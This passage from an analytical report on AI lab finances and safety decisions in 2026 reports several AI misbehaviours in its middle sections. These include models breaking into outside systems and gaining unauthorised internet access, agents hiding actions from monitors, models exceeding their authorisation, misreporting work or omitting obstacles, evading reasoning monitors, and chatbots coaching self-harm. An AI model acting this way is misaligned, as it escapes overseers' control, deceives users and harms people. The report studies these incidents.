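The day before Altman's announcement, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have barred companies from offering a chatbot to minors if it could foreseeably have sexually explicit conversations with them or encourage them to harm themselves. The technology industry had lobbied hard against the bill, and Newsom called it too broad. Under such a law, an age check that let 12 percent of minors through as adults would have been a serious legal risk. Several other states have passed or proposed laws that require websites to verify users' ages before showing them sexual material.

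In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17, with stricter limits on sexual and violent content. The chatbot must not use romantic language with them or suggest that it has feelings, according to 24tv.ua's *ChatGPT для подростков уже запущен, но у экспертов есть серьезные сомнения*. But OpenAI hadn't published error rates for its age prediction, so outsiders couldn't tell how many teenagers would receive the adult version by mistake. At the time, OpenAI was facing lawsuits from several families and preparing to sell shares, according to The Insider's *OpenAI запускает отдельную версию ChatGPT для подростков*.

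In October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others, and that the company had designed it to be agreeable and engaging to win people's trust. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) describes the measures OpenAI announced the following month against child sexual abuse material.

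### Meta's rules on romantic chat with children

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Like OpenAI, it later introduced new age restrictions and parental controls.

Meta sells advertising, so it gained when people spent more time in its apps, even though it didn't need the money from flirtatious chatbots. Meta's chatbot rules show only what the company was willing to allow, not whether anyone expected romantic conversations to increase use or whether earlier rules had been stricter.

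### Whether adults should decide for themselves

Altman defended allowing erotica by saying that OpenAI is "not the elected moral police of the world". He argued that society lets adults watch R-rated films and that a chatbot company can draw a similar line. Many adults already used ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for erotic role play, regardless of the rules. If a lab bans such role play, some of those people will move to smaller services that may do less to protect them.

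This argument is strongest for erotic fiction that an adult asks for, reads and then puts aside. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, wrote after Altman's announcement that people often confuse AI erotica with AI romantic relationships. She was more worried about the relationships because they would leave users "vulnerable to the AI company in many ways". For example, many users would feel they had to pay if a company raised the price of their AI partner, whereas most customers would respond to a more expensive story by finding another one.

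A lab could therefore allow erotic writing and still refuse to build characters that claim to love the user. OpenAI's plan to allow erotic text without images or voices was a step toward this. But erotica is less profitable without emotional attachment, because users who feel they are in a relationship with a character keep coming back. Built In's *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content* reports that critics called the plan "emotional commodification".

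Cardinell said in a 2025 interview about Nomi.ai that customers use companions to fill different gaps in their lives, and that a friendship with a chatbot may become romantic without anyone designing it to. Some lonely people may well be better off with such a companion than with nobody. It is hard to know whether companions make people lonelier or lonely people seek them out, as it is with ordinary heavy use of ChatGPT. OpenAI gave this lack of evidence as its reason to wait, although five months earlier it had been ready to launch without the evidence.

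Altman's argument doesn't apply to children, who can't consent, or to the women whose photographs people altered with Grok. An adult's freedom to look at sexual images doesn't include a right to make them of a colleague. Much of the harm from Grok fell on people who had never used it, so xAI couldn't detect that harm from customer satisfaction or subscription income.

### Whether the need for money explains these decisions

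| Company | Finances at the time | What it offered or allowed | What it did later |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Large losses | Romantic characters for subscribers, "Spicy" images | Blocked some images of real people, kept the modes |
| OpenAI | Large losses | Promised erotica for verified adults | Delayed it twice, then shelved it |
| Meta | Large profits | Romantic chat, even with children | Removed the passages, added parental controls |

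A shortage of cash does not seem to be the main cause. Meta had permissive rules even though it didn't need the income, and OpenAI backed away from a product it expected to sell even though it was losing billions of dollars. Three companies are too few to rule out a smaller effect, and they differ in much besides money.

Financial pressure did affect OpenAI, probably in both directions. In October 2025 it had reason to think looser rules would win back some lost use and bring in subscribers, and a month later it was discussing the decline in use with investors. In March 2026 investors worried more about its reputation. Altman's promise and its withdrawal could therefore both have had financial motives, and the withdrawal happened to favour caution.

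Investors' caution isn't a dependable safeguard. SpaceX was also about to list its shares in the spring of 2026, and it kept Grok's "Spicy" mode while warning prospective investors about it. Investors who disliked the feature had little power to remove it because Musk controlled the company, and they could tolerate it because Grok was a small part of a business built on rockets and satellite internet. OpenAI depends much more on ChatGPT's reputation and on a few very large backers.

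The investors reportedly complained that erotica would earn too little for the risk, not that it would hurt people. The same investors might want OpenAI to sell companion products if those products became much more profitable or courts dismissed the lawsuits. OpenAI has said that research on emotional attachment will come before adult mode. If it launched adult mode soon after a successful listing without publishing that research, concern about investors would look like the main reason for the delay.

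## Cases in which labs gave up revenue or time for safety

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both made decisions that gave up possible revenue or time. OpenAI shelved erotica, paused training, cancelled a model and postponed its stock market listing. Anthropic restricted one model and delayed training another. Both companies said they wanted to make their systems safer, but they also had business reasons for much of what they did.

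### OpenAI's training pauses

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused some of its training and moved resources to safety work (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 18 August 2026). It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September, it limited the most powerful cyber features to a small group of testers.

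OpenAI's next pause was wider: in September it stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

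OpenAI seems to have used the time well. Its tests exposed a security flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software relies on. But outsiders couldn't confirm that its systems were safe enough to restart. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but on 22 October the two groups said they hadn't verified the fixes.

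Both pauses show that OpenAI was willing to stop valuable work after incidents that would have been hard to ignore, which is easier than stopping before anything goes wrong.

### A cancelled model and its successor

In late September OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

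At the time, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors. That gave it a reason to show them its best new product, yet it withheld one. This is the best evidence that labs don't always hurry when they are about to raise money.

OpenAI lowered the valuation it was seeking in October just after technology shares had fallen over fears of excessive spending on AI (Ghaffary and Torrence, 2026, *OpenAI shifts valuation to $1.25 trillion as funding talks near final stage*). The fall in share prices explains the lower valuation at least as well as the cancelled model does.

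OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model called Sol on 17 November, promising better professional work at lower cost in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. According to the system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

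Poor reporting to users was one of OpenAI's reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may still have been an improvement on the cancelled model, since the system card compares it with GPT-6 rather than GPT-6.1. OpenAI also said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. But it released GPT-6.2 two days before Anthropic's listing, while it was still completing its own funding round. Money or rivalry could have influenced the timing of that release, even though neither stopped OpenAI from cancelling GPT-6.1.

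### OpenAI's postponed listing

Sam Altman told Fortune in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. He said that, given everything happening with safety, it would be an "ill-advised moment" to do so (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). Later that month he told journalists that OpenAI had to be able to make confident claims about the safety of its models before going public. "I don't want to put additional pressure right now," he said (Raj, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public*).

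Altman was conceding that investors' expectations could interfere with safety work. Chief executives have little reason to say this unless they believe it or need to explain a delay, and Altman may have needed to. According to Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, the 2027 date first surfaced in June, when he was reportedly holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. Stan counts the company's readiness as the second explanation and safety as the third, but adds that the safety explanation could still be true. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* suggests another motive, that OpenAI wanted to see how the market received Anthropic.

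OpenAI could afford the delay because it had raised $122 billion in March and could keep selling shares privately. According to Nairametrics, by late November it had raised $15 billion in its new round and was working with banks to reach wealthy individuals and ordinary investors. Anthropic received more than five times as much from its public offering, so OpenAI may have given up access to tens of billions of dollars by waiting, at least for a time.

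By staying private, OpenAI avoided having to meet analysts' forecasts every quarter, but it still had to impress investors. Its losses are so large that it must keep raising money, and private investors can ask about growth as persistently as public ones.

### Models and uses that Anthropic held back

In 2022, Anthropic chose caution over early sales and kept the first Claude for safety research. Anthropic was too small to serve a large audience, but it may have lost the chance to create the chatbot market when OpenAI launched ChatGPT months later.

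In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. Dario Amodei later wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on the blog Tech Trenches, quotes this remark and calls it defensive. Amodei had an obvious interest in describing the sacrifice as large. Still, Anthropic's sales depend heavily on new models. According to Yeni Safak, models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of its revenue in the most recent quarter.

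Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026) reports that an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos on the day Anthropic announced the model. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter despite the restriction. It might have grown faster with Mythos on general sale, but only if the company had enough chips to run it.

Anthropic said in August that it had paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Like OpenAI's pause, this one followed a failure, in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

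In early 2026 Anthropic refused Pentagon contract terms that would have removed its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. This put its government business at risk, and according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), its prospectus lists the Pentagon among the risks to investors. Some employees and customers probably approved of the refusal, which would have offset some of the harm to its business. More cash or a longer deadline would not have settled the disagreement over how the Pentagon could use its models, so this case shows the influence of a powerful customer more than the effect of a shortage of money.

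### Amodei's pledge and the delayed training run

On the day of Anthropic's listing, Amodei promised to take as long as safety required and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," according to Hindustan Times. He argued that the listing had strengthened the company's finances and therefore its resolve. Altman had postponed OpenAI's listing because he thought public investors would add pressure. Both could be right, because a listing brings in cash immediately but exposes the company to investors' expectations for years.

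Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals, Yeni Safak reports. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, the prospectus also disclosed that Anthropic had recently decided to delay training a new model "for more than a month". Anthropic was willing to delay this one project on its own, though thezvi reads the prospectus as ruling out a general slowdown unless its rivals slow down too.

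Amodei (2026) gave more details in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November. Anthropic had delayed pretraining from November to January. This is the stage when a model learns from vast amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to run it. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay, which makes it better evidence of voluntary caution than the pauses after break-ins.

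Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from developing and running models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. That was only about 2 percent of its staff, but they came from the teams that make its models more capable, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, and said it would wait 14 days before using any newly trained frontier model in research to make AI more capable.

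Anthropic reduced the lost time by continuing smaller experiments, which Amodei said would recover "some (but far from all)" of it. The company could also sell its recent models while it delayed their successor: Claude Opus 5.5, released in September; Haiku 5.5, released in October; and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, ten days before the listing.

*Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't check the delay, because Anthropic chose both the original date and the new one and will decide for itself when its safety work is good enough. It still concludes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Evaluators working inside the company could check the new date, but they would need a clear standard to judge whether Anthropic was ready, and the listing-day pledge doesn't contain one.

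### What the delays may have cost

Neither company has published how much its delays cost, though Amodei called Anthropic's "costly", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The estimates below use the companies' reported figures and simple assumptions.

| Decision | Assumption | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops training its most capable models for 11 days | It loses the use of computing worth what it paid Microsoft per day in 2025 | About $320 million |
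| OpenAI replaces an October release with one on 17 November | The new model would have raised sales by 10 percent from their third-quarter level | About $200 million to $500 million |
| Anthropic starts pretraining six weeks late | The finished model arrives six weeks late and would have raised sales by 10 percent from their third-quarter level | About $800 million |

The first estimate could be too high, because OpenAI could use idle training chips for other work, or too low, because its spending has grown since 2025. Either way, these sums are small for companies that raise tens of billions of dollars at a time. Anthropic's estimated loss is less than 0.5 percent of the more than $200 billion it had in savings and proceeds after its listing.

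A delay could cost a lab much more if customers moved to a rival and stayed there, because the lab would lose sales for years. For a company worth $1.3 trillion, a 1 percent fall in expected future profits could lower its value by about $13 billion.

Investors showed little sign of expecting such a loss. Anthropic's shares were up 8 percent at one point on the day of Amodei's essay, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026), citing the Financial Times. But the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay. It suggests only that a lab can announce a short delay without its share price collapsing.

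### Other reasons to slow down

Fear of lawsuits could explain much of what OpenAI did after the break-ins. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them might sue. Anthropic has warned investors that it too could be sued over harm from its models, CBS News reports. Shavell's theory predicts that the threat of lawsuits makes richer companies more careful, because courts can take more from them. Legal risk explains less of Anthropic's delay in training, since a model that doesn't exist yet can't have harmed anyone.

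Both companies also had reason to worry about new laws. Anthropic says in its prospectus that an incident at any frontier lab could lead to a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A lab might slow down to discourage strict rules or to influence what they require. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. The law would slow Anthropic's rivals, but Anthropic would also have to wait at least four times as long as it now does voluntarily, so the proposal is hard to explain as only an attempt to burden competitors.

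A shortage of chips could have made it easier for Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. Anthropic has at times had more demand for Claude than its contracted computing capacity could meet, so selling another large model widely would have meant buying expensive capacity or using chips that were serving existing customers. A training pause can also free some chips to serve paying users. But chips set up for training can't always switch quickly to other work, and idle ones are expensive because many of Anthropic's infrastructure costs are fixed, according to NDTV Profit.

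Business customers gave OpenAI a strong commercial reason to cancel GPT-6.1. A bank can't safely give an agent access to its systems if the agent exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. OpenAI had introduced a version of ChatGPT for financial firms on 10 September, and its sales to businesses were growing faster than its total sales, according to Estrada. Releasing a model that wasn't ready could have damaged the part of the business that OpenAI most wanted to expand. The safety problem was also a product defect, so cancelling the model served customers' interests as well as safety.

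Caution can also be good publicity. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising how powerful its products are by warning about them. Caution can help with hiring too. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He says he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies then become more interested in the same practice. If he is right, attracting better staff can make up for part of what a lab gives up by being cautious, and its rivals have a reason to copy it.

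A lab short of cash would still have some of these motives, because it would still face lawsuits and demanding customers, but it would find it harder to pay for idle chips or wait for a better model. OpenAI and Anthropic each raised more than $100 billion in 2026, so neither had to choose between a safety delay and paying its suppliers. Delays will be harder for Anthropic to fund after October 2027, when its computing payments rise to an average of about $116 billion a year. It could then owe more than $13 billion during a six-week delay, which it would have to cover with savings or sales of its older models.

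## How far public evidence can reveal a financial motive

Outsiders can often establish that a lab hurried a release, but rarely why. A lab that needs money has a reason to launch early, but so does a profitable lab whose rival has just launched, a lab whose users want a new feature, or a lab whose leaders sincerely believe the model is safe. A hurried release is therefore weak evidence that money was the cause.

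### How much a piece of evidence should change our minds

Bayes's rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how far a new piece of evidence should change a belief. Let F be the claim that a need for money changed a lab's decision, so that it would have decided differently if its costs were already covered. Let E be the evidence. Then:

odds of F after seeing E = odds of F before × P(E | F) / P(E | not F)

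P(E | F) is the probability of seeing evidence E if F is true, and P(E | not F) is the probability of seeing it if F is false. The evidence is strong when one of these probabilities is much larger than the other.

Suppose we think a lab is as likely as not to have a financial motive, and then learn that it rushed its tests. We might expect rushed tests with probability 0.6 if the lab had the motive and 0.5 if it didn't. The odds that it had the motive then rise from 1:1 to 1.2:1, or a probability of about 55 percent.

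Suppose a court releases a memo in which a manager tells staff to finish testing before a funding round closes. Even a lab with a financial motive would seldom write this down and then have to publish it, so we might give the memo a probability of 0.20 if the motive exists and 0.01 if it doesn't. Starting from even odds, the memo would raise the odds of a financial motive to 20 to 1, or about 95 percent. Someone who started at 10 percent would end at 69 percent after seeing the memo, but at only 12 percent after learning of the rushed tests.

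Not finding a memo is much weaker evidence. With the same numbers, the probability of finding nothing is 0.80 if F is true and 0.99 if it is false, so our belief in F falls only from 50 to 45 percent. Most labs' internal papers are secret, so the absence of incriminating documents does little to clear them.

Several weak pieces of evidence can add up if they are independent. Five rushed releases, each as informative as the one above, would raise our belief in the financial explanation from 50 to 71 percent. But if the lab hurried all five because the same rival was catching up, counting them separately would make that explanation look stronger than it is.

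### Which sources deserve the most weight

Internal documents and sworn testimony are the best evidence of a motive. People usually write internal memos without expecting outsiders to read them, and a witness who lies in court risks prosecution. However, the parties to a lawsuit choose which documents to show and which questions to ask. In Musk v. OpenAI, Musk's lawyers used testimony about missed safety reviews to attack Altman's credibility, but the testimony didn't establish what part money had played.

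Securities filings are the next most reliable source, because a company that misleads investors can face lawsuits and prosecution. The US securities regulator doesn't vouch for the contents, as Anthropic had to note on the cover of its prospectus. Companies also have reason to make the business look attractive and to list every conceivable risk, since listing risks protects them in court. The most informative passages are admissions that a company would rather not make.

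Anthropic estimated that customers who break its rules supplied 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026). That is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Anthropic continues to earn money from these customers while it investigates them, so it has a financial reason to investigate slowly. The estimate doesn't show that Anthropic has delayed any investigation, and some of the customers may have broken commercial terms that have nothing to do with safety.

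Former employees who speak under their own names are a weaker source of evidence than filings. Journalists can question them, and they risk their reputations if they are wrong. But people who leave are often unhappier than those who stay, and those who still own shares have a reason to keep quiet. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of OpenAI shares in 2024 by refusing to promise never to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. His refusal is good evidence that he was sincere, but a sincere researcher may still not know why executives picked a launch date.

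Anonymous reports are harder to judge because readers can't tell how much each source saw. They also overrepresent misconduct. Suppose a lab hurries 20 of its 100 releases and tests the other 80 carefully. If staff leak accounts of 30 percent of the hurried releases and 2 percent of the careful ones, the press will describe about six hurried releases and one or two careful ones, and readers would conclude that the lab usually hurries.

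Company posts have the opposite bias, since a lab decides which of its sacrifices to publicise. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed reasons to distrust Anthropic, including its enormous computing deals and its dropped pledge to pause. Dario Amodei replied by listing decisions that had cost the company money, such as holding back Mythos and blocking many biology requests. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei conceded a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each. The two lists support different conclusions largely because each man chose different parts of the same record.

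Even calls for caution can have a commercial explanation. Hindustan Times reports that Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said the labs' warnings seemed intended to win over investors before their stock market listings. He was inferring a motive from public behaviour, so his claim is hard to prove for the same reason as a claim that money hurried a release.

A release's timing alone is the weakest evidence of a financial motive, because large labs raise money often. If a lab talks to investors for five months of the year and releases a model every month, about five releases will coincide with the talks by chance. A lab might also schedule its fundraising around a launch it had already planned.

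The lab that discloses most is the easiest to criticise. Anthropic used 93 of the 335 pages in its filing to describe risks, while SpaceX used 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News. Anthropic is also the only one of the five labs known to have published a recent figure for safety's share of its research computing. Critics can therefore attack it for using just 6 percent on safety, but they have no comparable figure for the other labs. Judging labs by their number of known faults would favour those that publish little, and might encourage others to publish less.

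### Four tests for a financial motive

One test is to compare a lab with itself before and after it raises money. If financial pressure cuts into testing, testing should get shorter as a funding round approaches and longer after it closes. This comparison controls for lasting differences between companies, such as a more cautious culture. Researchers would need each model's original launch plan, its actual launch date and the time spent testing it, along with rivals' launch dates. Labs publish launch dates but rarely the original plans.

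Another test compares labs that have plenty of cash with labs that don't. The labs would need to be in similar competitive positions, because a lab close behind the leader may hurry even if it has plenty of cash. With only five labs, even a perfect result would be weak evidence. If two of the five were short of money and money made no difference, those two would still be the two hastiest one time in ten by chance.

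Studies of tax breaks and oil prices suggest that a better test is how a lab acts after suddenly gaining or losing money for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic's listing raised a record sum, but the company had expected the money for months and had already decided to delay its next training run. CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* reports that Anthropic also lost business when the Defense Department barred it as a supplier. But the ban followed Anthropic's refusal to lift limits on military use, so it was related to safety.

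OpenAI's autumn funding round, which the company reduced after AI shares fell, is a more promising case. If OpenAI released its safety budgets and launch plans, researchers could compare those from before and after the fall. They would also have to check that safety decisions hadn't caused the change in funding. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large technology companies, lost more than $600 billion in the two trading days after Amodei called for slower development in September, according to Hindustan Times.

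The most direct evidence of a financial motive is what the people making a decision said at the time. Board minutes, launch memos and messages from before the decision would be best, since managers can choose a more respectable reason afterwards. Researchers would also need to know which alternatives the managers rejected, because a manager can write that a launch will please investors even if the lab would have launched at the same time anyway.

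The table sorts 11 reported episodes by the explanation they support under each test. Anthropic's dropped pledge appears more than once because the company cited both cost and rivals.

| Test | Favours a financial motive | Favours another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of funding rounds | GPT-6.2 Astra's release | GPT-6.1 Astra's cancellation; Anthropic's dropped pledge |
| Rich and poor labs | GPT-4o's week of tests; xAI's companions | Gemini 2.5 Pro's late report; Meta's chatbot rules |
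| Sudden gain or loss | None | None |
| Reasons given or reported | ChatGPT's erotica plan; Fable 5's data retention exemption; Anthropic's dropped pledge | OpenAI's clause about rivals; OpenAI's "code red"; Anthropic's dropped pledge |

Eleven episodes from five labs are too few for statistical analysis, and six of them come from OpenAI. They aren't a random sample either, because we know about them only through journalists, lawsuits or the companies themselves. Most entries in the first two rows would also fit the opposite column under slightly different assumptions. For instance, OpenAI may have released GPT-6.2 in November simply because it was ready.

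### Financial reports and audited computing shares

Quarterly accounts can show when a lab is under financial pressure. Every frontier lab except OpenAI must now publish them, directly or through a parent company. OpenAI therefore has to disclose less about its finances than the others, although it has relied most visibly on new investment.

A lab's financial position can change quickly. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). With quarterly figures for safety staff and testing time as well, researchers could see whether a worse quarter led to cuts in either, but labs don't have to include those figures in their accounts.

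Independent auditors could fill part of this gap by checking how much computing each lab uses for safety. No frontier lab appeared to have published an audited figure by December 2026. A useful audit would have to apply the same definition of safety work every time and compare the lab's planned use of computing with its actual use. If a lab planned to give safety 10 percent of its research computing but gave it only 6 percent, the auditor could ask where the rest went and who decided to move it.

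Labs don't want rivals to know how much computing power they have, but an auditor could confirm what share goes to safety without revealing the total. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which outside evaluators see commercially sensitive information about computing and training and then publish their conclusions.

A new law could make some audits compulsory. By 1 December, Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, to require more reporting of safety incidents. Her version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems do most of the work of building new models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which cites Politico. Congress hadn't passed the bill, and those audits wouldn't necessarily cover safety budgets.

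### Evaluators inside the labs

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a lab with access to its staff and systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model misses earlier dangers, including those that arise while the lab uses a model internally. Apollo hopes to do this work, so it has an interest in the argument. But an evaluator present during development is also more likely to learn that a lab dropped a test or moved a launch date.

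These arrangements were still at an early stage in December 2026. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups on 16 November, but Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that they fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

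The evaluators may have financial conflicts of their own. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluations, and the two companies already had a joint business group, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. Several evaluators signed an open letter arguing that a group assessing a lab shouldn't have other significant business with it. A nonprofit evaluator that uses its own funding avoids this problem, but the lab can still limit what the evaluator sees.

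Evaluators also study risk rather than motive, so most of their findings won't show why a lab made a decision. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove in public. A lab could make similar claims about financial pressure, such as "we set no launch date until the tests were complete". An evaluator could check that claim against calendars, launch plans and messages, but only if its agreement with the lab covered management documents as well as models.

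### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees are more likely than outsiders to know when money changed a decision, but they can lose their jobs for reporting it. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that the firing had nothing to do with her objections. She denies the accusation.

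In October OpenAI fired three more employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If so, their silence would make later decisions harder to investigate, whatever the reason for the firings.

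Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but a lab can often shorten its tests to please investors without breaking any law. California has passed a law with protections for AI workers, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). A federal bill would protect current and former employees, as well as contractors, who report that a company failed to respond to a specific danger, even if the company broke no law. Senator Chuck Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). An employee who knew only that investors wanted an early launch might still have to connect that pressure to a danger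 before the law protected her.

Investigators with legal powers can demand internal documents without waiting for an employee to come forward. In October, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, formally demanded information from Anthropic about the safety and security of its products. Democrats, who won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, have promised to investigate AI companies and can issue subpoenas from January. Either inquiry could uncover memos explaining a release decision, although the public may never see what the companies hand over.
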